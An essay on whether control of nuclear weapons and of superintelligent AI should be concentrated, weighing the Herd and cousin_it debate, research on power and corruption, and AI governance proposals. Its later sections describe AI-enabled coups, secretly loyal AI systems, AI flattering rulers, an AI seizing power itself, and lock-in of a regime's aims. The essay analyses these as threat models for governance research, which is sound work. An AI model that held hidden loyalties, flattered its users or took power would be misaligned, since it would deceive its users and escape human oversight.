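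Her reading of the Second Amendment is unusual. Presidents have also fought large conventional wars without a declaration, in Korea for example, so a critic could say that Congress gave up its power over war for reasons that have little to do with nuclear weapons. Another reply is that nuclear weapons protect democracy at home, because a country that relies on them does not have to militarize its society. The most common reply is that missiles can arrive within half an hour of launch, which leaves no time for a vote.

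Van Buuren finds that the reply about speed applies only to retaliation, which is much less than its supporters think it covers. In 1985 American officials estimated that they would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe, long enough to consult at least a few legislators. Even retaliation can often wait, because submarines would survive an attack. India plans to strike back only after its government has had time to recover.

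The elected leadership, however, might not survive, and she finds a paradox in this. If an elected person must give the order, that person has to give it before the missiles land, and therefore alone. The alternative is to authorise someone else in advance. British submarines carry sealed letters from the Prime Minister for use after an attack, and voters do not know what is in them.

Deterrence creates a second difficulty, because it may depend on a bluff. Suppose most citizens want to threaten retaliation but never to carry it out. They cannot elect a candidate who promises this, since the promise would destroy the threat, so a candidate who is bluffing has to say the same things as one who means it.

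Van Buuren thinks that governments could avoid much of this secrecy and concentration if they accepted a little less certainty about deterrence. Even then, nobody could reverse a launch, and most of the people whom a nuclear war would kill have no vote in the countries that might start one. Americans and Russians together make up only about 6% of humanity. This objection may be too broad, since a large country's interest rates and carbon emissions also affect foreigners who cannot vote there. Her narrower point, that Congress could require its own consent for a first strike without slowing retaliation, is more useful. Members have proposed such a law several times since 2016, but none of their bills has passed.

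### Safety: fewer holders than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Today nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

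Supporters of concentrated control can fairly claim the limited spread of nuclear weapons as a success, but the nuclear powers achieved it partly by giving other countries reasons to go without the bomb, as well as by denying them the technology. American allies such as West Germany and Japan had less need of their own bombs because the United States protected them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that gave up the bomb got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, which the nuclear powers have not kept very well, to work towards disarmament.

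The treaty also relies on inspectors visiting nationally owned plants, which is close to the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues rejected as hopeless when they argued that only international ownership would work. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb. In most countries, though, inspection has worked much better than the consultants expected, so they were largely mistaken about the need for international ownership.

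The only two uses of nuclear weapons in war took place in 1945, when only the United States had the bomb and no other country could retaliate in kind. This counts against the view that a sole holder is safest, although the United States was then fighting a world war, and it did not use the bomb again during its four-year monopoly.

The long peace is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, there would still have been a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without one:

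0.99^81 ≈ 0.44

Accidents have also nearly caused disaster. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that one simple switch had prevented a detonation. Van Buuren notes that disobedience, equipment failure and the weather have averted other disasters, and that secrecy makes it harder to learn from these near misses.

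Scrutiny from outside the chain of command has sometimes made nuclear weapons safer. In 1960 members of a congressional committee visited bases in Europe and found a lone American sentry guarding allied aircraft loaded with American bombs. The experts in charge had accepted this arrangement, but the committee members' alarm led Kennedy to order coded locks for the weapons in 1962.

The few states that held the bomb still built many weapons. The American and Soviet stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959 and tens of thousands later. Nuclear states also harmed their own citizens and others under their rule. Secrecy allowed the French government to expose thousands of civilians to radiation during its tests in Polynesia. The model comparing twenty holders with one measures only the chance that somebody causes a catastrophe, so it leaves out this harm.

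### How far AI resembles the bomb

The first plan for controlling the bomb depended on controlling uranium, and AI has no close equivalent to that material. Advanced chips come nearest, since few companies can make them. But the same chips run ordinary products, and better algorithms keep reducing the number a developer needs.

Stealing AI is also more useful than stealing a bomb design. Barnard and colleagues divided the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities, and expected the knowledge to spread first. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb in 1945, but the Soviets still needed four years and enormous factories to build one. A thief with a model's weights needs only computers to run the model.

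Nuclear work is easier to detect than AI development. Hanford and Oak Ridge were huge, and American aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust. Large data centres are visible too, but a satellite photograph does not show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

Atomic energy had few civilian uses yet in 1946, so Congress could nationalize the whole field without taking anything away from the public. A similar law for AI would disrupt businesses, hospitals and schools. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies pay for most AI development, whereas governments paid for the bomb. They add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it is sure it can retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which a government could decide it had enough. That makes a stable standoff harder to imagine. The dangers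 of AI are also harder to demonstrate. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did no comparable damage.

One difference between AI and atomic research has shrunk since 2021. AI was much more open then, but the leading companies now keep some of their strongest models from the public.

The similarities are mostly political. In both cases, scientists in many countries knew the basic principles, officials disagreed about how long a lead would last, and each side had reason to fear what the other was doing in secret. The same work serves both peaceful and military purposes, so a promise to use it only for peace is hard to check.

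The consultants warned that inspectors must know as much as the people they inspect, and this applies at least as strongly to AI. Atomic inspectors in 1946 would have known what a uranium mine looked like, but an AI inspector has to recognise a dangerous ability that even the developers may not have noticed, in a system that may be out of date within months.

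## Whether secure power makes its holder better or worse

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb cannot show how a ruler behaves when nobody can threaten him, because Truman had to win an election in 1948, Congress controlled his budget, and Stalin had the larger army in Europe. Someone who controlled a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might have no voters, generals or rivals to worry about. Every argument for concentrating control depends on the holder using its power well, and supporters of a single AI project also have to assume it will keep doing so when nobody can force it to.

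In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote that "Power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, thinks the second half is probably wrong.

### Herd's case for the secure ruler

In 2026 Herd debated the question with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. They exchanged private drafts about ten times over a month, revising in response to each other's points, and published the result without agreeing. Both would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence that simply obeys its owner. They disagreed about whether it would be worse for a few people to have one or for very many people to have powerful AI.

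Herd's longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Most people wish others more good than harm.
2. Rulers have mostly caused suffering because they feared rivals, wanted scarce resources or had bad information.
3. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals, no shortages and an honest adviser.
4. People who are safe, comfortable and well informed become better over time.
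5. Therefore most rulers with such power would end up treating people well.

Many kings and their families risked torture and death if the king lost power. Herd thinks fear of this made the kings cruel. He also thinks greed would matter much less if the ruler could make everybody richer than a king by giving an order to a machine. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%.

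Some everyday evidence supports the first premise, since most people look after their children and pets and give at least a little to strangers. The second is a claim about history, for which Herd offers examples but hardly any data. He says, without giving a count, that mismanaged famines have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has. His other main example is Russian serfdom, and he says everything he knows about it came from asking two AI models.

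The third and fourth premises are both conjecture. The third is about a machine that nobody has built. The conclusion depends most on the fourth, but nobody has observed a person living with secure and absolute power. Herd calls his uncertainty "relatively well-calibrated", but forecasters check their calibration against outcomes, and there are none here. He acknowledges most of this and concludes that the whole subject is far too uncertain to bet the future on.

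cousin_it answered with King Leopold II, who was a tolerable monarch for the Belgians while his agents in the Congo killed and mutilated people to obtain rubber. Leopold had the same character in both places, but in Belgium he faced a parliament. Herd replies that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need the rubber. That is a fair reply as far as motive goes, but the case also bears on information. Missionaries and diplomats published detailed accounts of the atrocities for years. Leopold responded with a press campaign, and he gave up the colony in 1908 only under pressure from abroad and from the Belgian parliament.

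One commenter on Herd's essay objected that ordinary evil consists of hurting people for pleasure or profit, so finding such motives does not excuse anyone. Abundance would remove some of these motives but not all. Herd says that landowners' sexual exploitation of serfs was probably not rare, and material wealth does not stop people from wanting sex or admiration.

### Selection, comfort and flattery

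People who want power badly and will do anything to get it are more likely to win it. Herd accepts this. He guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but thinks such people are over-represented among the powerful. Suppose that exactly 1% of people would be horrible rulers, and that each of them is ten times as likely as anybody else to win absolute power. The chance that the winner is one of them is:

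(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1), or about 9%

That is already near the top of Herd's range. If they are thirty times as likely to win, the figure rises to 23%. Herd rightly points out that people also gain power by seeming trustworthy, but someone can seem trustworthy while he needs support and stop once he doesn't.

Comfort may also fail to improve an ordinary person. One reader of the debate argued that people usually examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and that a superintelligence could supply endless distractions from anything unpleasant. The reader asked whether a three-year-old who got everything he asked for, and never faced a difficulty he had not requested, would grow up to be even a fairly decent adult.

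Herd expects that a ruler with centuries to think would sooner or later choose something wiser than yachts and palaces. But with that much time he might also make a permanent change for the worse, such as altering his own mind so that he never doubted himself again. Suppose that each year there is a small chance g of a lasting change for the better and a small chance b of a lasting change for the worse, and that whichever comes first is final. In the long run the chance of the good result is close to:

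g / (g + b)

If a ruler is as likely to change for the better as for the worse, he has a 50% chance of ending up better, however long he lives. For a 90% chance, changes for the better would have to be nine times as likely as changes for the worse. More time therefore helps only if something already makes the ruler more likely to improve than to get worse.

Herd thinks criticism would push the ruler to reflect, because he would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon and would ask his AI whether they had a point. But people who feel powerful may see less need to ask. *Power Moral Clarity and Punishment in the Workplace* (2015) argues that a sense of power makes right and wrong look less ambiguous, and so makes people readier to punish an apparent offence severely. A ruler who already finds moral questions easy is unlikely to spend centuries reflecting on them.

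The ruler could also order the AI to flatter him. Herd concedes that present AI models flatter their users, but he expects a superintelligence to do so only on request. He thinks the sort of person who seizes control is unlikely to ask, because asking would be an act of weakness. In a footnote, however, he says that leaders tend to collect sycophants and that people avoid those who raise painful questions, so he expects leaders to tell their AI to be sycophantic too. The footnote seems more realistic than the main text. cousin_it points to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions on Claude as a sign of what officials want from an AI. Refusing an order is different from telling an unwelcome truth, but a ruler who can stop an AI from refusing his orders can probably also stop it from telling him what he doesn't want to hear.

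### What people do with a little power

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, reports two experiments at a Swiss business school that gave students limited power over each other's money. The first experiment randomly selected 162 students as leaders. Each leader had one or three anonymous followers in the same room and chose how to divide real payments.

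By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's payment by 20. Or he could take 50 extra points at a cost of 60 to the follower, which left the pair poorer overall. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180. The estimated chance that a leader chose one of the selfish options was:

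| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment, with 168 leaders, tested whether people would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The leaders then made fifteen decisions in three stages. Some got two more followers in the second stage and could choose the very selfish option in the third. Among leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 47% of those with less power never acted selfishly in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with more. People who scored as more honest on a personality test started out less selfish, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of extra power.

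These leaders were secure in one way, because their followers could not retaliate or even identify them. Many of the leaders still took the money, which counts against the idea that safety alone makes people generous. But Herd could reply that they gained by taking it, whereas his ruler would already have everything.

The design also makes it hard to tell what effect "power" had. Bendahan and colleagues kept the total harm of the ordinary selfish option at 60 points, so with three followers each lost only 20, and leaders may have felt they were hurting each person less. The fourth option offered a much larger temptation. The experiments lasted minutes or hours. They show that people with more opportunity take more, but they don't clearly show that power changed anyone's character.

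Leaders with high testosterone responded most strongly to extra power, but this finding calls for caution. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a study of a large group of young adults, found no link between hair testosterone and how much people shared in a similar game, though it did not vary their power.

Katherine DeCelles and her colleagues got a more hopeful result in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They first measured the "moral identity" of 102 undergraduates, meaning how important it was to them to be caring, fair and generous. They then asked some to write about a time they had felt powerful, and others to write about an ordinary day. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, each student could take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took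 too many, nobody could win.

Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among students who had recalled having power, those with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and those with a strong one took 5.5. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern in who admitted cheating their employers. This evidence suggests that power strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has, which would make the choice of ruler matter even more than Herd supposes.

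The two studies reached different conclusions about whether good character protects people from being corrupted by power. They also measured character differently. Neither result is a good guide to how a ruler would behave, but the Swiss one seems better because the Swiss leaders actually had power, while DeCelles's students only remembered having it.

Other researchers have also questioned whether the results of memory exercises like this replicate. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues found in four experiments that the effects shrank or reversed when people had trouble remembering a time when they had power. This may explain some failed replications, but it also means that a result can depend on how easily a student remembers an example, which has little to do with ruling.

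*Power Increases Hypocrisy*, an earlier paper co-written by Joris Lammers, reported that powerful participants condemned cheating more than powerless ones but also cheated more. The pattern reversed when people thought their power was illegitimate, so a ruler convinced of his right to rule might be more dangerous than one who doubts it. Another co-author was Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who invented the data for dozens of papers. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an online collection of research, warns readers about Stapel but adds that, according to Lammers, the committee investigating the fraud cleared this paper.

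Some evidence supports Herd's claim that insecurity does harm. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power tell more lies to promote themselves. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, describes signs of unhealthy cardiovascular strain in powerful people who might lose their position. But relieving their stress may not make them less cruel. The review is also somewhat uncritical, since it repeats a claim that standing in a powerful pose changes people's hormones, although a larger experiment had failed to confirm this in 2015.

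### Autocrats, growth and famine

The stakes are much larger in historical cases, but it is harder to separate the ruler's effect from the country's. *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, addresses this problem by comparing economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents since the Second World War. Voters and plotters often remove a leader because the economy is already changing, but the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash is more or less random.

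Growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain. A leader one standard deviation better than another adds an estimated 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, enough to make a country about a third richer after twenty years. The effect was strong in autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures, and was not detectable in democracies.

Their test shows that unconstrained rulers make more difference, for good or ill, but not that they are usually bad. A supporter of concentrated power could therefore argue for a good autocrat. William Easterly and Steven Pennings showed in *Leader Value Added* (2020) that one is hard to recognise. Growth varies greatly for reasons unrelated to leaders, so a country's growth under a ruler is a poor measure of the ruler's contribution. They could clearly distinguish a leader's own effect on growth from zero for only a small minority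 of leaders.

Autocrats' official records make the problem worse. Luis Martínez compared reported growth with satellite images of lights at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%. Autocracy also seems to be worse for growth on average. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per head by about 20% after 25 years.

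Famine gives the clearest evidence against unaccountable rule. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because newspapers report hunger early and governments that ignore it lose elections. cousin_it makes a similar point about India, where famines killed many millions under British rule. The last great one, in Bengal in 1943, killed two or three million, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence.

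China had the worst famine of the twentieth century from 1959 to 1961, during Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. Most estimates put the deaths between 15 and 45 million. Local officials had exaggerated the harvests to please their superiors, and Sen writes that the government at one point believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. This fits Herd's view that bad information kills more people than malice. He also cites a Soviet official who promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled later output.

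But Mao had a chance to learn the truth in July 1959, when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him privately about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against people who shared Peng's doubts, and the worst of the famine followed. An honest adviser with no fear of death would have told Mao the same thing, and he could still have refused to listen.

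Elections and newspapers seem to be good at preventing sudden, visible disasters but much worse at making governments deal with constant hunger and disease. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that independent India's ordinary death rate was enough above China's to cause as many extra deaths every eight years as the whole Chinese famine.

### A ruler who needs nobody

All of these rulers needed other people. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* points out that armies need soldiers, governments need officials and economies need workers, which spreads some power through any society. Advanced AI could replace all of them with systems loyal to one person, and soldiers could then no longer protect a crowd by refusing to fire on it.

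Herd concludes from this that a ruler who needs nobody's labour has no reason to exploit people, while cousin_it concludes that such a ruler also has no reason to keep them alive and well. cousin_it says the United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and took their land. Herd answers that the settlers wanted the land, and that a superintelligence could find resources elsewhere. If so, the subjects' lives would depend entirely on the ruler's preferences. cousin_it adds that the ruler might prefer new creatures of his own design, or might try to make everybody share his religion.

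Oil provides a partial test, because a ruler who can sell it to foreigners needs much less tax or work from his people. *The Oil Curse* (2012), by the political scientist Michael Ross, found that since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely than others to become democracies. Their rulers have differed widely in how they treat people. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and education, but citizens are only about a tenth of the population, and the migrants who do most of the work have far fewer rights. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per head, yet most of its people stayed poor. In 2017 a French court convicted the president's son of laundering embezzled money.

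This evidence suggests that a ruler who doesn't need his people can be generous or indifferent, and that he may be generous only to those he counts as his own. We can't use it to estimate how likely either outcome is under a ruler with a superintelligence. Even an oil-rich dictator has to keep his guards loyal, and he can't get unlimited wealth by asking for it. Those differences could strengthen or weaken Herd's case, because a ruler who doesn't need to bribe guards has one less reason to steal, but he also has no guards who might restrain him.

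Competition between rulers would make matters worse on either account. If several rulers had powerful AI, those who spent least on their people could spend most on defeating the others. cousin_it sees this as a reason to expect bad treatment from any small group of overlords, while Herd sees it as a reason to prefer a single overlord.

### The kindly master

Even if Herd is right and the ruler becomes wise and generous, Philip Pettit would still call the ruler's power domination. In *Republicanism* (1997) he describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with her. She can spend every day as she likes, but only because he allows it. He could stop her at any time and nobody could stop him, so she has good reason to watch his moods and stay in his favour. Pettit says that she is not free, because freedom requires that nobody has this kind of unchecked power over her, whether or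 not they use it.

On this view, one person dominates another when he can interfere in her choices without having to respect her interests or opinions. A kindly master therefore dominates his slave even if he never interferes. A tax collector interferes with citizens but does not dominate them if the law is fair and they can contest it. Hobbes had denied that the difference between interference and domination matters. He remarked that the city of Lucca had *libertas* written on its towers, but its citizens were no freer from the state's demands than the sultan's subjects in Constantinople. James Harrington, his republican contemporary, replied that even the greatest man in Constantinople kept his head only as long as the sultan wished.

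Herd jokes that a future ruler called Sam might make everyone celebrate Samday every week for a thousand years, which he considers a minor drawback in an otherwise splendid future. Pettit would worry more about people being unable to refuse the holiday, or to stop the ruler from imposing something worse next, than about the holiday itself.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes on the future of AI, used this idea against a single project that reaches AGI first and gains power over the rest of the world. He compares such a project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which Altman also used as an image for the lure of AGI. Whatever the project intends, other people, companies and countries would suddenly be at its mercy. Some might be happy with the result, but Cotton-Barratt thinks there would still be something illegitimate about how it came about. He contrasts it with persuading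 others to share your values or earning influence by selling them things they want.

Cotton-Barratt also expects the power to change those who hold it. People behave well partly because they depend on others of roughly equal power, who can disapprove of them or stop cooperating. If a project no longer needed anyone else, its members would lose that reason to behave well. He doubts that society has ever found a reliable way to make individuals good, and thinks it has mostly arranged for them to need each other.

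He thinks an international coalition would be better but could still lack the consent of the citizens it claimed to represent. Several projects would help, unless they colluded. He also suggests that one project might train the best models and license many companies to adapt and sell them, although whoever granted the licences would remain a single point of control.

Cotton-Barratt calls his argument deliberately one-sided and allows that a single project may be unavoidable or even the best option available. He mainly wants the people deciding whether to build one to recognise what they would be doing to everybody else, because he fears that they might otherwise do terrible things and call them the safer option.

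### When avoiding catastrophe might justify domination

Consequentialists reply that extinction would also end freedom. If giving one holder control is the only way to prevent human extinction, it would be strange to refuse on the grounds that the survivors would have a master. Most people would rather live under a kind ruler than die in a plague that someone made with AI.

The reply works only if the benefit outweighs the harm of domination, which exists even if the ruler turns out well. Suppose the single authority that replaces twenty holders, and cuts the chance of a disaster from 9.5% to 0.5%, also has a 5% chance of becoming an equally bad tyranny. If either outcome counts as a harm of 100, the single holder looks better by 9 − 5 = 4. But everybody else also lives under unchecked power for certain, even if the ruler is kind. Someone who rates that harm at much more than 4 should prefer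 the twenty holders, while someone who rates it at 1 should not. No experiment can determine the right number, though people can explain why they chose theirs.

A consequentialist who ignores the harm of domination itself has to say that the kindly master's slave has nothing to complain about. Few people would want to say that, so most supporters of a single holder should grant that domination is a real loss. They also have to grant that their case depends on predicting how one person or group will behave over a very long time, based on poor evidence.

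Pettit's followers also have to concede that domination is sometimes acceptable, because otherwise they would have to let everyone die if that were the only way to avoid it. Pettit treats freedom from domination as a goal for institutions to promote rather than a rule that nobody may ever break, so he could in principle accept some domination now to prevent more later. Spreading the technology would not automatically reduce domination. If a thousand people each had a weapon that could kill everybody, the rest of humanity would live at the mercy of all thousand. Pettit's test is whether the people affected can check the holders, however many there are.

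One compromise is to grant the power for a short time. The early Roman republic appointed a dictator in emergencies and normally expected him to step down within six months. The custom lasted for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC and Julius Caesar later had himself made dictator for life. An enforceable time limit would reduce the domination, but it would not satisfy Herd's argument, which depends on a ruler whom nobody can remove. Herd blames the cruelty of kings on their fear of people who could take their power, and a ruler who knows he can be removed has the same reason to be afraid.

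## Whether a single holder can be kept accountable

A time limit on emergency power is only useful if somebody can enforce it. When Sulla first marched on Rome, in 88 BC, all but one of his senior officers deserted him, but his soldiers stayed and he took the city. If the soldiers had deserted too, he could not have taken it. When people have been able to hold rulers to account, it has usually been because the rulers needed their help and they could refuse it.

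### Soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers

David Hume observed in 1741 that even a sultan who drove his subjects like animals had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Kings also needed money. Charles I of England ruled without a Parliament for eleven years, until he had to call one in 1640 to pay for a war against the Scots.

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the city's trains and cut off its electricity. Kapp fled after four days. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building.

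Refusing orders does not always stop a ruler. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him and used other commanders, and the army killed at least several hundred people. A ruler can survive a few refusals if he can find replacements, and AI might supply as many as he wants.

### How AI could take their place

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy.

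The process could start for ordinary reasons. A ministry uses AI to process claims because it is cheaper, and an army uses it to fly drones because it reacts faster than a pilot. As the systems improve, they take over work that requires judgement, and the people who used to do it leave. Any of those people could have delayed an illegal order, leaked it or refused it. Eventually the leader needs so few people that a refusal no longer makes a difference. If AI also produces most of the country's wealth, strikes and tax revolts lose their effect too.

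Copies of one AI model also tend to make the same choice. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one model replace them, and the model has a 5% chance of refusing that sort of order, the chance that they all obey is 95%. Real officers influence one another, and a plot can survive some refusals, so the true difference would be smaller.

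Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors. The first is that the head of a government or an army could fill it with AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law. The second is secret loyalty, where the people who build an AI system train it to serve them while it appears to serve its users. A government might then buy the system in good faith. The third is exclusive access. A few people might have AI much better at strategy, persuasion or hacking than anyone else's, and might use it to gain power before others knew it existed.

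All this assumes AI considerably more capable than the models of 2026. Replacing an army would take years, and a legislature that saw it happening could forbid it. The risk of secret loyalty is harder to dismiss, because nobody would see it. The staff of AI companies may be the first people to lose their power to refuse. OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave. That threat would have worried the board much less if AI had been doing most of the research.

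A coup of this kind would also be dangerous for its leader. A commenter on an online post of Forethought's paper argues that someone who seized power with AI would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI had its own aims, it would be well placed to take power itself.

### A regime that might never end

Even rulers nobody could overthrow have died, and their successors have usually wanted something different. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes of change. A regime could store an exact description of its aims, together with AI systems that understood them and did not age. When a new question arose, it could restart an original copy of the AI and ask it. The copies could also check one another for changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such a regime could pursue the same aims for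 millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it also had enough economic and military power to defeat any outsider.

The part about storage is the most convincing. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of damage every year, and once a year a machine compares the copies and restores the majority version. With three copies, the chance that damage reaches a majority in any one year is about 0.03%. With nine, the chance of this happening at any time in a million years is only about 1%. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Every copy would also preserve any mistake in the original description.

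Finnveden and colleagues also assume that people can give an AI the aims they intend. If they cannot, the regime may lock in aims that nobody chose. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, had earlier relied on lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admitted that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and colleagues' 2022 paper supplies much of the missing analysis, but it argues that lock-in is possible without showing that it is likely. A ruler may not want to bind the distant future. If rivals survive, a regime that refuses to change may fall behind them, so permanent lock-in requires either one dominant holder or an agreement among all the powerful ones.

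A government that its citizens could not remove would be worrying even if it lasted fifty years rather than trillions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI, and warns that agreements to share power may be feasible only before AI starts to improve very quickly.

It illustrates the problem of speed by imagining the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Courts and legislatures are slower still. Anthropic waited five months for a ruling on its dispute with the Pentagon, and a project that improved its AI every week could be far out of reach by then.

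### Three keys and one appointer

Suppose a single AI project adopts a rule that nobody may deploy a new model until three people have each turned a key. One of them checks whether the model is safe, one whether its intended use is legal, and one whether it has a hidden loyalty to anybody. If three separate bodies appoint them, and each has an independent 70% chance of refusing an illegitimate deployment, the chance that at least one refuses is:

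1 − 0.3^3, or about 97%

A project director who appoints all three keyholders can choose people who usually agree with him, so he does not need to bribe or threaten them. If each has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that the rule stops him falls to 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. If he can also dismiss anyone who refuses, he can keep making appointments until all three will turn their keys.

In October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Nixon still failed to stop the investigation, because Congress and the courts did not work for him. Public anger soon forced him to accept a new prosecutor, the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over his tapes, and in August 1974 he resigned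 because Congress was about to remove him.

Appointing the key-holders separately is not enough if the director's engineers can run the model without the keys. The rule is stronger if the keys are parts of a code that decrypts the model's weights, although someone could still copy the weights while the model was running. But if each key-holder wrongly refuses 10% of good deployments, requiring all three keys will block 27% of them. Requiring only two would reduce that to about 3%, but also lower the chance of stopping an illegitimate deployment from 97% to 78%.

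James Madison warned in 1788 against relying on "parchment barriers" to restrain the powerful. A policy stops restraining the holder once he disobeys it, unless people independent of him control something he needs, such as money, chips or soldiers, or have comparable AI of their own. This makes it difficult to keep a single holder accountable, because the more of these things other people control, the better they can restrain him, but the less concentrated control becomes.

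### Dividing the work, or sharing the model

The simplest design divides authority inside the project. One team trains the models, another tests them, and a third decides who may use them, while a permanent log records every instruction the models receive. The testers can withhold approval, and an auditor who reads the log can spot a suspicious order. If the director ignores the testers or the auditor, they can resign, go to court or tell the legislature. These powers are real as long as the project needs its staff and the government obeys its courts. They would weaken as AI took over the staff's work, unless the legislature had its own experts and access to the best models.

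*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending the separation of powers to society as a whole. It treats some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises, with each checking the others. It claims that AI now makes decisions with the kind of effects that large organisations have, not that AI is a person. This helps show where power has moved. But an AI system cannot check the state if the state trained it, and the design assumes a liberal democracy whose institutions can already distribute power, which a successful coup would destroy.

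Cotton-Barratt suggests that one project could license its models to many companies. Rivals, newspapers and opposition parties would then have AI nearly as good as the project's own. The licensed companies could notice if the models behaved oddly and help people resist a takeover, but they couldn't control what the project trained.

How much protection this gives depends on where the models run. If the companies reach them through the project's servers, the project can cut everyone off at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in a single evening, but it cannot take back weights stored on the companies' own computers. Those copies would help protect the public from the project, but they would also increase the danger from thieves and from the companies themselves.

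### A satellite company as a model for AGI

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Hadshar look for a way to restrain the leading country without asking it to give up its lead. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. The United States could have built one alone, and no ally pressed it hard to share. It chose a joint project mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated the best terms they could get.

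The arrangement worked well. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the Moon landing in 1969. Members made most decisions unanimously. When they renegotiated the agreement, as the Americans had promised, they capped the American share of the votes at 40% and took management away from the American company that had run the system.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed proposal on this history. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Members would ban the training of frontier AI models outside the project.

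| | Intelsat, 1964 | Proposed AGI project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, and never less than 50.5% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | The United States can decide alone | The United States can decide alone |
| Major decisions | The United States plus 12.5% of the votes, or 8.5% for some decisions after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders |
| What allies could do if the United States broke the rules | Refuse to build or allow ground stations | Use kill switches, withhold their parts of the encrypted weights, or stop supplying chipmaking equipment |

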